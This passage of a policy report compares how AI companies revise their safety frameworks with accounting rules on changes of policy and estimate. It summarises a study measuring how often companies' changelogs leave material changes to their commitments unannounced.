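The European time limits suggest that outside approval would not delay major changes much, though AI companies might object that it is too slow for a technology that changes every few months. Karnofsky spent about a year working towards version 3.0, and 49 more days would have added relatively little. The objection is stronger for small corrections, which Anthropic has made as often as once a month. Clinical trial rules partly address this problem by letting sponsors act at once against immediate hazards and, in some places, make administrative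 changes without prior approval. Similar rules could let AI companies tighten a safeguard immediately but make them wait for approval before loosening one.

Finding a suitable reviewer would be harder. Ethics committees have established procedures and can judge an amendment against a long history of similar trials, whereas outside review of AI companies is still new, as Karnofsky objected. Accounting has a less demanding arrangement, in which a company's own auditor must state whether a voluntary change of policy is preferable.

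## How accounting handles changes of policy

Suppose a shop buys a lamp for $10, buys an identical one later for $14, and then sells one for $20. Its profit is $10 if its accounts treat the older lamp as the one sold, and $6 if they treat the newer lamp as the one sold. Accountants call the first method first-in, first-out (FIFO) and the second last-in, first-out (LIFO), and American rules allow both. Tax aside, the shop has the same cash and the same lamp on the shelf under either method.

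A company can raise its reported profit by changing its accounting method, without selling anything more. Investors then have to guess at the company's motive, as readers of a revised safety framework do. Accounting rules require the company to justify the change and publish its effect on each figure, though they do little to settle what the motive was.

### Policies, estimates and errors

Listed companies in most countries follow standards from the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB). Its rules on changes are in *International Accounting Standard 8 Basis of Preparation of Financial Statements*, or IAS 8. The standard was called *Accounting Policies, Changes in Accounting Estimates and Errors* until a newer standard, IFRS 18, moved some general rules into it. Companies have to apply IFRS 18 for financial years that begin in 2027 or later. The main paragraphs on changes in policy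 and estimates in IAS 8 keep their old numbers.

American companies follow the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), whose equivalent rules are in Topic 250 of its codification (ASC 250). *Accounting changes and error corrections* (2025), a handbook from the accounting firm KPMG, quotes Topic 250 at length.

Both boards distinguish policies, estimates and errors. A policy is a rule a company follows in preparing its accounts, such as FIFO. An estimate is an amount the company can't measure exactly, such as how much its customers will fail to pay. An error is a mistake the company could have avoided by using reliable information available at the time. The numbers in brackets are paragraphs of IAS 8.

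| | Change of policy | Change of estimate | Correction of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a company makes one | A standard requires it, or the new policy gives reliable and more relevant information (14) | Circumstances change or the company learns something (34) | The company finds a material mistake in earlier accounts (41–42) |
| What happens to earlier figures | The company restates them (19, 22) | They stay as they were (36) | The company restates them (42) |
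| What the company discloses | What changed, why a voluntary change is an improvement, and the effect on each line (29) | What changed and by how much (39) | What the error was and the correction to each line (49) |

Changing an estimate can greatly change a company's reported profit. Suppose a company buys a machine for $1 million and expects it to last five years, so it charges $200,000 a year against profit. After two years, it raises the machine's expected total life to ten years. It spreads the remaining $600,000 over the next eight years, so the yearly charge drops to $75,000. The first two years' accounts don't change, because the company used the best information it had at the time.

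IAS 8 doesn't require a company to give its reasons for a change of estimate. Under paragraph 35, if it is hard to tell whether a change is one of policy or of estimate, the company treats it as a change of estimate, so it doesn't have to give reasons then either. American rules are stricter about some of these cases. A company that adopts a new formula for depreciating a machine doesn't restate past years, but it still has to justify the formula as preferable to the old one.

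Companies have less reason to call a change a correction, because they would have to admit that earlier accounts were wrong and restate them without hindsight. For example, a company that miscalculated what it owed its staff for sick leave has to ignore a severe flu season the following year when it corrects the figure.

ASC 250 also has an equivalent of the planned revision. Some depreciation methods include a switch to equal yearly charges at a set point in an asset's life. If a company planned the switch when it adopted the method, making it on schedule isn't a change of policy.

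### Restating the year before

FASB gives an example of retrospective application, which means applying a new policy to past years as if the company had always used it. In the example, which KPMG reproduces, a company uses LIFO for its first two years and changes to FIFO at the start of the third. It pays 40% tax and shares 10% of its profit with its staff.

| | Year 2 as first reported (LIFO) | Effect of the change | Year 2 restated (FIFO) | Year 3 (FIFO) |
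|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | $3,000 | 0 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Cost of goods sold | $1,000 | −$60 | $940 | $1,100 |
| Selling and administrative costs | $1,000 | 0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Profit sharing | $100 | 0 | $100 | $96 |
| Profit before tax | $900 | +$60 | $960 | $804 |
| Tax | $360 | +$24 | $384 | $322 |
| Net profit | $540 | +$36 | $576 | $482 |

The cost of goods sold is the opening stock plus purchases, minus the closing stock. Under FIFO, the stock is valued $20 lower than under LIFO at the start of year 2 and $40 higher at the end, so the year's cost of goods sold is $60 lower under FIFO.

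Without the restatement, a reader would compare $540 with $482 and see an 11% fall in profit. Profit actually fell 16% when both years are measured by the same method.

Older international rules could make the comparison even more misleading. As the IASB explains, they let a company include the whole accumulated effect of a change in accounting policy in the current year's profit. In this example that effect is $24 after tax, which would have raised year 3's profit to $506 and made the fall from $540 look like only 6%.

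The company also has to show its year 3 results under the old method, LIFO. Its net profit would have been $470, so the change added $12.

FASB does not ask the company to work out how it would have acted under the new method. If the company had used FIFO in year 2, its staff would have earned another $6 in profit sharing. The company decides to pay them the $6 in year 3, so it records the cost in year 3's accounts and not in the restated figures for year 2.

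### Who has to be convinced

ASC 250 contains a presumption that a company will keep an accounting policy once it has adopted it. The company can overcome it by showing that another accepted method is preferable, meaning that the method would improve its financial reporting. This presumption is stricter than the one against loosening that Karnofsky wanted readers of safety frameworks to drop, yet companies still make changes they can defend.

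The handbook sets out which justifications for a change are acceptable, drawing partly on guidance from the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets. A company can't change its method just to save tax, or just because the rest of its industry uses the new one. It can cite a new computer system that makes a more accurate method possible, or its business plans, though outsiders will find the plans much harder to check. If it later abandons those plans, a justification it gave in good faith remains valid, but it needs a new one to return to the old method.

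Public companies usually need their auditor's support as well. Under Rule 10-01(b)(6) of the SEC's Regulation S-X, a company that voluntarily makes a material change of accounting method must file a letter from its auditor with its next quarterly report. In this preferability letter, the auditor states whether it judges the new method preferable in the company's circumstances.

The SEC introduced the requirement in the 1970s, over the objections of some auditors. Arthur Andersen (1976), then one of the largest accounting firms, complained that auditors had to decide which methods were preferable when neither the profession nor the SEC had set criteria. Under SEC staff guidance, auditors without such criteria rely on the circumstances the company describes and any other significant information they have. An accounting firm can therefore support a change from FIFO to LIFO at one client and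 the reverse at another. If the two clients seem similarly placed, the SEC staff may ask why each change was preferable.

The auditor has a separate duty in the yearly audit report. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of American public companies, and its standard *AS 2820* (2008) requires the auditor to check the company's justification for the change and its disclosures. If they are adequate, the auditor adds a paragraph that identifies the change and directs readers to the company's note about it. If they aren't and the effect is material, the auditor must issue a qualified opinion, which makes an exception for that point, or an adverse one, which rejects the accounts as a whole.

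Auditors add a paragraph to their report for every material change of accounting policy, even when the change is an improvement and they don't suspect the company of anything. They don't add one for ordinary changes of estimate.

### What managers do near a limit

The closest accounting parallel to a safety commitment is the debt covenant, a promise a borrower makes in a loan agreement, such as to keep its net worth above a set amount. A borrower that breaks this promise is in technical default even if it has made every payment, and the lender can raise the interest rate, add restrictions or demand repayment. The borrower measures its own net worth, just as AI developers do their own measuring for most capability thresholds.

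In FASB's example, the company's net worth at the end of year 3 is $2,658 under LIFO and $2,694 under FIFO. If the company had promised its bank to keep its net worth above $2,680, switching from LIFO to FIFO would have prevented a default.

Sweeney (1994) compared 130 firms that had broken covenants with similar firms that hadn't, and found that managers made accounting changes that raised reported income as default approached. *The Effect of Technical Default Cost on Discretionary Accounting Decisions* (HassabElnaby, Mosebach and colleagues, 2014) examined 221 firms that went into technical default between 1994 and 2000, covering the year of default and the two years before it. Managers raised reported income both by changing accounting methods and by adjusting accruals, which are entries for income and costs that don't match the year's cash payments. They did more of both when they expected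 default to cost more.

Managers who relied more on one of these techniques tended to rely less on the other. Similarly, a company under pressure could leave the text of its safety framework unchanged but interpret it more leniently, which anyone who checks only the text may miss.

Both samples consist of firms that defaulted, so they leave out any firm whose accounting changes kept it within its limits. Firms in trouble may also have honest reasons to review their methods. HassabElnaby and colleagues describe the evidence from before default as mixed. Healy and Palepu (1990), for example, found no support for the idea that managers change their accounting to avoid breaking covenants. *Large-sample evidence on the debt covenant hypothesis* (Dichev and Skinner, 2002) used a larger and more representative database of private loans and found clear support for it.

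Poor performance can have a similar effect without a covenant. Lilien, Mellman and Pastena matched successful and unsuccessful firms in the same industries, measuring success by ten years of shareholder returns. The unsuccessful firms were more likely to make accounting changes that increased income.

Changes of estimate, which need the least justification, show signs of the same behaviour. CFO Dive, a trade news site, reports on a study of 4,452 of them made between 2006 and 2018. About 58% increased income, and most of the changes moved earnings into line with stock analysts' predictions. The researchers concluded that companies appear to time such changes to meet targets. A change of estimate can still be reasonable even if its timing is suspiciously convenient.

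Companies also have some choice over how visibly they correct errors. If an error made a US company's past accounts materially wrong, the company has to reissue them, in a "Big R" restatement. If the error was immaterial in each past year but has built up so that correcting it all at once would distort the current year's accounts, the company revises the old figures the next time it presents them, in a "little r" restatement. Paul Munter, then the SEC's acting chief accountant, reported in 2022 that little r restatements had risen from about 35% of all restatements in 2005 to nearly 76% in 2020. Companies may have been making smaller errors, but managers also make the first judgement about whether an error is material, and they have an obvious reason to prefer the less visible correction.

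Accountants do not judge materiality by size alone. A small error can be material if, for example, it turns a loss into a profit. Under IAS 8, accounts break the rules if they contain even an immaterial error that the company made deliberately to present its finances in a particular way. Safety frameworks need a similar rule for small edits.

Some lenders protect themselves by excluding accounting changes from the covenant calculation, so a borrower that changes its method must still meet the covenant under the old one. *The importance of accounting changes in debt contracts* (Beatty, Ramesh and Weber, 2002) found that interest rates were 0.84 percentage points lower when the loan agreement excluded voluntary changes. The estimate adjusts for differences between the borrowers who accept each kind of agreement, although such adjustments are rarely complete. Preferability letters had existed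 for decades by then, so lenders apparently didn't consider an auditor's approval enough protection.

### Sorting edits to a safety framework

The same three categories can help an auditor of framework changes decide what to ask for. A policy is what the company has committed to do and when. An estimate is a measurement or judgement the company makes in applying that commitment. An error is wording or a figure that was wrong given what the company knew when it published it.

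| Edit | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic lengthens the interval between full evaluations from three months to six (version 2.0) | Policy | It changes what the company must do |
| Google DeepMind removes the figure of "2x" from its threshold for AI research (version 3.0) | Policy | It changes the trigger, even if the company only meant to sharpen it |
| Anthropic compares AI progress with its fastest past pace as well as its expected pace (version 3.4) | Policy | Under IAS 8, a new basis of measurement is a new policy |
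| A company raises its estimate of the current pace from 1.7 to 1.9 times the baseline (invented) | Estimate | The rule is the same and the evidence is new |
| A company raises the score at which a biology test counts as a warning, after a study of how much help novices need (invented) | Doubtful | The score could be a way of measuring the danger or part of the promise |
| A framework gives staff "30 days" to report a breach, but the board had approved "3 days" (invented) | Error | The board's paper shows what the company meant |

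Under IAS 8, the biology score would count as an estimate because the case is doubtful, and the company wouldn't have to give a reason. That default would work poorly for safety frameworks, because the company has an interest in the lenient answer and no auditor checks the choice. The American treatment of depreciation formulas is a better model. Under it, the company could apply the new score from then on without reopening past decisions, but would have to show that the new score detects the danger better than the old one.

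A developer that calls an edit a correction should have to identify the decisions it made under the faulty wording and say whether the right wording would have changed them. At present it can call an edit a "clarification" without this review. Requiring the review each time would give the developer a reason to use the word only for real mistakes.

Companies can also avoid the categories by claiming that an old rule doesn't apply to a new situation. Applying a new policy to a new kind of transaction isn't a change of policy, but the SEC staff has warned that the transaction must be clearly different in substance. KPMG gives the example of a company that buys a group of factory assets and, two years later, a group of properties. The difference in industry doesn't by itself justify a different method. A developer that exempts a new model from testing because it is an "agent" and not a "chatbot"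 should likewise have to show that this difference makes the model less dangerous.

### Reporting under the old version

The company in FASB's example applies the new method to year 2 and the old method to year 3. A developer that revises its framework could make both comparisons. Applying the new version to past models would show whether it would have caught the ones that the old version caught. Applying the old version to current models would show what the developer no longer has to do, which is usually what critics want to know.

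For a transition period, the developer would therefore report both what the old version would have required of each current model and what the new version requires. The table shows both for Anthropic's July 2026 change to its AI research threshold, with the same invented figures as before and an actual pace of 1.7.

| | April wording | July wording |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.8 (expected pace without AI) | 1 (fastest past pace without AI) |
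| Acceleration | 2.1 times | 1.7 times |
| Has the company met the threshold? | Yes | No |
| Would a heavily redacted Risk Report need full external review because of this threshold? | Yes | No |

If the figures are sensitive, the company could publish only the last two rows. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic could have said whether it met the April wording without revealing its forecasts.

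Outsiders can't establish a motive from a report like this. But if the old and new versions required the same of every model for the next year, the loosening gave the company no relief in that year, which is weak evidence against capitulation. If the old version would have required a delay and the new one didn't, outsiders would know that the revision made a difference and that its justification deserved close attention. A manager who wanted to drop a rule just before it applied would also know that the company would soon have to publish the comparison.

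A fixed period of a few months could end before the next important model arrives. It would be safer to continue for at least a year and until the company has assessed a model that comes close to the old threshold.

Frequent revisions complicate the comparison. Anthropic revised its framework five times in 2026, and readers would not want five parallel reports. The company could instead compare the current version with the one in force a year earlier, which would also prevent a series of small edits from hiding a large total change. When Anthropic declared in November 2026 that it had crossed its AI research threshold, the version from a year earlier was 2.2. If the acceleration in AI research also met that version's threshold, Anthropic would have had to report under this approach that its old policy required security against theft by state-level attackers.

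Other organisations could copy the lenders. A government department that buys access to a model could write the current version of the developer's framework into the contract, so that later revisions wouldn't change what the developer owed it. The developer might charge more for this, just as borrowers pay more to keep their flexibility.

### Objections to the comparison

Developers would have to maintain old tests and spend time running them. Readers would also learn nothing from some tests, like the quick biology tests that Anthropic's models now mostly pass. Accountants have an exemption for similar problems. A company doesn't have to restate a past year if it can't do so after making every reasonable effort, but it has to explain why. A developer could use the same exemption for a test that is no longer informative. It could also limit the comparison to triggers and consequences, and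 skip procedural details such as how many weeks of testing the old version required.

The lack of a common unit is harder to overcome. The company in FASB's example can subtract a $24 rise in tax from a $60 fall in costs and report that its profit rose by $36. Nobody can subtract the loss of a pause requirement from the gain of an extra Risk Report. Days of delay and the number of models covered are countable, but neither measures danger. The developer would have to report each requirement separately and leave readers to weigh them, so two careful readers could disagree about whether the revision weakened the framework overall.

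The old version may also be too vague to apply. If it required the company to keep risks "acceptable", the company would have to decide what that meant for a model that didn't exist when it wrote the rule, and it could usually conclude that the old rule was no stricter than the new one. Auditors test such judgements in restated accounts, and a developer's comparison would need outside review to be as credible. Preferability would be even harder to judge, because accountants compare methods that their profession already accepts, and nobody has drawn up a list of accepted safety thresholds. A reviewer of AI frameworks would therefore have more reason than Arthur Andersen did to complain about missing criteria.

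The comparison could also discourage ambitious promises. A developer that relaxed strict rules would have to publish an unflattering report, which it could have avoided by starting with weak ones. Karnofsky's regret about the ambition of Anthropic's first policy suggests that this risk is real. Accounting avoids some of the problem because every company must follow the same standards and choose from the same accepted methods. A legal minimum for the content of AI safety frameworks would help, because developers would gain less by promising little at the start.

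Even a willing developer can report only the changes it has identified. If it overlooks a deleted sentence, or decides the deletion was too minor to mention, the comparison will omit whatever that sentence would have required.

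## Changelogs, redlines and itemised lists

Anyone can find a deleted sentence by comparing the old and new versions of a framework side by side. This is slow, because a framework contains dozens of commitments and a rewrite can move or reword most of them. Many readers rely on the company's account of the revision instead. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, found that, by a strict standard, these readers would not learn of 64% of the material changes.

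### Four kinds of revision account

Zhu sorted 19 revisions by seven companies according to what each company published about them.

| Kind of account | Revisions | Example | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | All of xAI's revisions | Nothing |
| Narrative | 4 | Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0 | The main themes, and usually the reasons |
| Itemised | 6 | OpenAI's twelve-item changelog of April 2025 | The changes the company chose to list |
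| Redline | 5 | Anthropic's marked-up copy of version 3.1 | Every change of wording, but not which ones matter |

Even a large change can go unnoticed when a company doesn't describe what it changed. In December 2025, xAI's rule was to deploy a model only if it gave dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, an honesty test. In June 2026, the company replaced that threshold with a general judgement about whether each risk was acceptable, and it published nothing about the change.

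Anthropic is the only company that publishes redlines. Its policy page links to redlines for version 2.2 and for each small revision since April 2026, but not for version 3.0. That omission is understandable, because version 3.0 was a complete rewrite and a redline would have marked almost every line, but it left readers without a full record of the company's largest revision. Williams and Freund provided a partial record in their own account of the changes.

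Companies often give reasons for a change without saying what it was. In its February 2026 changelog, Microsoft wrote that it was "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", but did not mention that it had doubled the interval. The company had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, and it now promises to do so at least every twelve.

That line gives a justification for changing the framework, whereas an itemised list names each material change and its direction. An auditor trying to detect capitulation needs both, because a good reason for one change may not explain another that the company didn't mention.

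Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria. They also compared successive versions of the xAI and Google DeepMind frameworks and found that some commitments had weakened without a clear justification. Zhu gives several examples, drawing partly on this comparison. In August 2025, xAI weakened its promise to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", so readers could no longer tell who was responsible. It had also promised to update a model's safety case, the structured argument that the model is safe enough, after testers attacked the model. The new version allowed updates "if deemed necessary".

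### What counts as a silent change

Zhu collected every public version of the twelve companies' frameworks that could still be found, along with related documents and the companies' accounts of their revisions. The main analysis covers twelve revisions by seven companies. Zhu left out revisions with redlines, reasoning that a redline shows every edit.

Zhu traced each commitment in the old version to its counterpart in the new one, then searched the new version for commitments with no predecessor. For each of the resulting 710 entries, Zhu recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed, relocated or added the commitment. A relocated commitment survives only in another document or among non-binding recommendations.

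Zhu used a four-step scale to judge how strongly a commitment binds. The strongest step covers "must", "will" and plain descriptions of current practice, followed by "intend" or "aim", then "may" or "consider", and finally "recommend". A company that changes "we will test" to "we aim to test" has therefore weakened a commitment. Dropping an item from a list that begins with "including" also counts as a material change, because the company had promised to cover everything on the list, but dropping an item introduced by "for example" normally doesn't.

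Zhu then asked what someone who read only the company's account would learn about each material change.

| Status | What the reader learns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | This commitment changed, and in which direction | OpenAI lists its new clause about rivals' releases |
| Partly announced | Something about this subject changed, but not how | Microsoft mentions its "update cadence" |
| Silent | Nothing about this commitment | OpenAI drops a promise of outside access |

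The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the account doesn't identify. The strict version counts partly announced changes as silent, and the lenient version doesn't:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

OpenAI made 42 material changes when it replaced the first Preparedness Framework in 2025. It announced 18, partly announced 14 and did not announce 10. The strict rate of unannounced changes, which includes the partly announced ones, is 24 / 42 = 0.57. The lenient rate, which excludes them, is 10 / 42 = 0.24. For the 14 partly announced changes, readers knew roughly where to look but had to compare the two texts to learn what had changed.

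Even a change counted as "announced" may not be named in the announcement. Anthropic's version 2.2 included a promise to delete model weights, which the company removed in version 3.0. In its post about the new version, Anthropic said it was adopting "more realistic unilateral commitments" but did not mention deletion. Zhu counts the removal as announced because the post describes loosening this class of commitments.

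### Three changes compared

The original wording shows why these distinctions matter.

| Revision | Old text | New text | What the company published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind 3.0 (2025) | AI "Can or has been used" to accelerate progress substantially, "(e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates" | AI "Has been used" to accelerate progress substantially "from historical rates" | It had "sharpened" its capability levels |
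| OpenAI, second version (2025) | OpenAI will "continue to enable external research and government access" | OpenAI may use outside evaluators at its discretion | Nothing about this change |
| Meta 2 (2026) | "Do not release" a high-risk model | "Deploy with mitigations" | The change, in those words |

Google DeepMind removed the figure "2x", the fixed baseline of 2020–2024 and the word "can" from its threshold. Accounts of the change usually focus on the figure, but "e.g." introduced it, so by Zhu's own rule for examples, dropping it might not be a material change. The old text covered a model that was able to double the pace of AI progress, while the new text requires that someone has already used the model to accelerate progress. That may matter more than the missing number, since a threshold based on ability can give a warning in advance. Zhu's note on the change mentions only the number,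 which shows how easily even a careful reader can miss part of an edit.

OpenAI dropped a 2023 promise that covered government access as well as independent research and was meant to allow deeper testing of new models. None of the twelve items in its changelog mentions this. The changelog also omits a new footnote, under which models that OpenAI makes by compressing or fine-tuning a model that was below the High threshold will ordinarily need no extra safety measures. OpenAI may have had good reasons for both changes, but readers of the changelog wouldn't have known to ask for them.

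Meta's entry makes clear which way the rule moved, but it simplifies the change. The old framework also called for measures to reduce the risk to a moderate level. The new one forbids outside deployment of a high-risk model unless Meta has strong evidence that its safeguards will withstand attack and reduce the risk to that level. Zhu therefore codes the change as mixed. The rest of the changelog is less informative. Meta listed seven items for a revision with 81 material changes, and the strict silent rate was 67%.

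A fourth example is harder to judge. In its first framework, Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to meet its safety rules. Version 2.0 said that if required safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Zhu found no mention of this change in the company's account, which also described Anthropic as maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic could reply that it had kept the substance, since its policy still required pausing training in some cases as late as version 2.2. But a changelog entry quoting both passages would have let readers decide whether the substance had changed.

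### How much the accounts left out

Companies published some account of eight of the twelve revisions, which together contain 392 material changes. The last two columns give the silent revision rates.

| Revision | Kind of account | Words | Items | Material changes | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | Itemised | 4,710 | 11 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | Narrative | 14,274 | 3 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
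| OpenAI, first to second | Itemised | 1,971 | 12 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | Narrative | 863 | 3 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | Itemised | 358 | 6 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | Itemised | 1,353 | 7 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, first to second | Itemised | 291 | 6 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, first to second | Narrative | 2,139 | 3 | 24 | 71% | 25% |
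| All eight | | | | 392 | 64% | 30% |

A longer account isn't necessarily more complete. Anthropic wrote more than 14,000 words about version 3.0, mostly to explain its reasoning, but by the strict standard it left 58 of 86 changes unmentioned. One of these was the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind wrote 358 words about version 3.1 and had the lowest rate of unmentioned changes by the same standard.

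Itemised accounts did slightly better than narrative ones, with a strict rate of 61% against 70%, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Zhu also found that companies that published more separate items tended to omit less, with a rank correlation of −0.58. This evidence is weak because, with only eight revisions, the correlation would have to be about −0.74 to meet the usual standard of significance, and it almost disappears (−0.13) when the number of items is divided by the number of changes.

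A single redline provides a more direct comparison. Zhu separately traced Anthropic's revision from version 3.0 to 3.1 and found five material changes, four of which weakened a commitment. The redline marked all five. By the strict standard, a reader who had only Anthropic's other two accounts would have missed two of them, including a change to which internal models a Risk Report has to cover. Anthropic's policy page described two clarifications and "a number of smaller edits for style and clarity". A reader of that page would not have expected any weakened commitments, though the study doesn't measure the size of the changes and the weakenings may have been slight.

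The redline contained 15 edits. Six were editorial, and the other nine made up the five material changes. It doesn't mark which edits belong to which group, and Anthropic has not publicly explained whether two of the five material changes made the framework stricter or weaker.

### Whether companies are quieter about weakening

Weakenings, including removals and relocations, made up 75% of the changes to existing commitments. That figure leaves out 173 commitments that companies added, so it doesn't show that the frameworks became weaker overall. With the additions included, weakenings made up about 48% of all material changes.

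By the strict standard, companies did not announce 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. There are three reasons to treat this gap as only weak evidence that companies publicise good news and play down bad news.

Google DeepMind accounts for most of the difference between how often companies announce weakenings and how often they announce strengthenings. Across its two revisions, it clearly announced none of its 23 weakenings but 11 of its 17 strengthenings. The other companies did not announce 65% of their weakenings and 59% of their strengthenings. Weakenings went unannounced more often than strengthenings in seven of the eight revisions, but four of those seven contain no more than four strengthenings each.

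Zhu's significance test for the difference (p = 0.022) also treats every change as independent. They aren't independent, because changes in the same revision share an author and an announcement. Zhu makes this point about the comparison between itemised and narrative accounts, and it applies equally here.

The difference also nearly disappears under the lenient standard, by which 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings are silent, meaning that companies omitted them entirely. Companies were more likely to be vague about weakenings. They named the subject but not the direction of 37% of weakenings, compared with 22% of strengthenings.

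Zhu considers two explanations from the sociology of organisations. The first draws on Diane Vaughan's study of the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, which described how specialists in a large organisation can each see only part of what it is doing. By analogy, the people who write a changelog record the changes they intended and overlook the rest. That would leave gaps, but there is no obvious reason for them to favour the company. The second is that organisations show outsiders one set of rules but work by another, so they advertise what they add and say less about what they loosen. Zhu thinks this better fits the difference between how additions and loosened rules are reported, but does not infer any intent to conceal. Much of that difference comes from one company, so the first explanation may be enough for most of the others.

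For the same reason, silence is poor evidence of capitulation. If every capitulation and 70% of other weakenings were silent by the strict standard, learning that a weakening was silent would multiply the odds of capitulation by only about 1.4. If 33% of other weakenings were silent by the lenient standard, it would at most triple the odds. Silence is more useful for identifying which changes still need an explanation.

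### How far to trust the numbers

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, first coded the entries following written rules. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 entries one by one and accepted the other 466 after a check of 45 found one that needed changing.

When the model repeated the task three times, its answers often differed from Zhu's on which changes the companies had partly announced. Zhu re-examined the disputed entries, had fresh copies of the model code them blind, and reviewed the remaining disagreements. This lowered the lenient rate from 53% to 30% but the strict rate only from 67% to 64%, so the strict rate is more robust.

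Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty entries and got strict rates of 52% and 55%, compared with 58% from Zhu's codes for the same entries. Their agreement with Zhu about what companies had announced was about 0.6, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. That is below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions.

There was no second human coder, so a misreading that the models share could go unnoticed. The models also all come from Anthropic, whose two revisions account for 165 of the 392 changes. Zhu has published the entries with the quoted passages, which is a better safeguard than agreement between similar models because anyone can check a disputed code against the original text.

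The rate also depends on how finely a researcher divides the text. Suppose a company announces one change and silently deletes a sentence promising to test for biological, chemical and cyber risks. Half of the changes are silent if that sentence counts as one commitment, and three-quarters are if it counts as three. When Zhu grouped the changes by section, and treated a section as announced if the company had announced any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

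The study has no comparison group, so it can't show whether AI companies are unusually secretive. Medical researchers sometimes disclose less. Holst's team found that only two of 161 papers disclosed a changed primary outcome, although that is a single, serious kind of change, whereas Zhu counts many minor ones.

### Files that change or disappear

A company's account of its revisions is of little use if the company later edits the document without changing its name. Zhu found nine cases in which a company replaced a framework file but kept the same version label or web address. Most of the edits were trivial, such as a corrected surname or a missing line in a table of contents.

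Meta's replacement for version 1.1, which Zhu dates to March 2025, made substantive changes. The original framework covered models that would match or exceed the most capable existing ones. The replacement dropped the words "match or", so it no longer covered models that only equalled the frontier. Meta also replaced "catastrophic outcome" with "threat scenario" as the event that would stop it from releasing a model. Both texts were labelled version 1.1, so a citation to that version could refer to either set of rules.

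Outsiders can detect that a file has been replaced by checking its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Changing even one comma will almost certainly change the hash. Zhu published a hash for every file in the collection, so readers can check whether their copy matches. If it doesn't, they still need to compare the texts, because the change may be trivial. When OpenAI replaced its framework file in June 2025, it fixed some punctuation and removed a duplicated passage, which changed the hash but none of the commitments.

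A hash doesn't show when the company published the file. For that, outsiders need a dated copy from a third party, such as the Internet Archive, which saves web pages. They also need copies at short intervals, because they can't reconstruct a version that was online only between two captures. xAI, for example, replaced its August 2025 framework within two days.

The Midas Project, a nonprofit, runs an AI Policy Watchtower that logs changes to AI companies' policy documents, including ones the companies didn't announce. Both a running log like this and a study like Zhu's require access to the old texts. The log can alert people while a change is still new, whereas the study comes months or years later but can compare companies systematically.

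Anthropic has made it impossible for outsiders to check one of its changelogs against the earlier texts. The changelog for its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to meet legal requirements, covers four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. The first three were no longer on the hosting portal when Zhu collected the files. The March 2026 entry states that Anthropic revised its risk tiers in all four categories "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments". Without the earlier text, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether it raised or lowered the tiers. Anthropic could make that check possible by restoring the three files, which would take almost no effort.

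The compliance framework also matters to anyone who audits the Responsible Scaling Policy, because Anthropic moves commitments between the two documents. Version 2.2 of the policy included plans for independent audits of the company's security. Version 3.0 dropped these plans, and a more general promise of testing and independent review appears in the compliance framework. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 doesn't connect the dropped plans to that promise.

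### Anthropic's archive of safety goals

Anthropic keeps a fuller history of the non-binding goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap than most companies keep of their binding rules. Its archive of former goals lists each goal's original text, the date Anthropic set it, the target date and the outcome. A separate log records every change to the goals.

Readers can check a claim of success if they have the goal's original wording. In October 2026, Anthropic reported completing a goal on finding jailbreaks, which covered safeguards against both chemical and biological weapons. The company describes comparing its method with bounties for its biological weapons safeguards, so a reader who has the original text knows to ask how it assessed the chemical weapons safeguards.

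The archive is limited because Anthropic decides which modifications are meaningful enough to include. Anthropic also redacts parts of the public Roadmap, so outsiders can't follow changes to those parts. It shares the full version only with its full-time employees, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report groups the changes from several revisions of the company's policy under five headings. A reader who last looked at the policy in the spring can start there without working through each redline.

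### A duty to publish an itemised list

Zhu proposes that the law should require developers to list each material change to a commitment and its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. California already requires a justification for material changes, and the European Union's code of practice calls for a changelog of how and why the framework changed. Zhu argues that a company can satisfy either provision with general statements. The strict silent rate was 60% for the three revisions before California's law took effect in January 2026 and 67% for the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to determine the law's effect, but there is no sign that companies became more forthcoming.

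Itemising the changes would take modest effort. Anthropic would have needed 86 entries for version 3.0 and OpenAI 42 for its second framework, a few pages in each case. A language model can prepare a first draft, as one did for Zhu, and the company's staff know which edits they intended. Sponsors of clinical trials already complete a similar table for each amendment.

A company could still comply in form only. It could publish a redline with hundreds of marks and leave readers to find the few that matter, a risk that Zhu acknowledges. It could combine a dozen changes in one entry about "updated governance procedures", or describe a loosening as an improvement. California's law doesn't define a material modification, so a company could also decide that a change wasn't material and leave it out.

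Publishing an itemised list alongside a redline would prevent much of this. The list would give the old wording, the new wording and the direction of each change, with separate entries for the parts of a mixed change. Readers could then compare the list with the redline. If the company left a redlined edit off the list, it would be implying that the edit was immaterial, and critics could challenge that claim. The check would be quick for a small revision like Anthropic's version 3.1, which had 15 edits.

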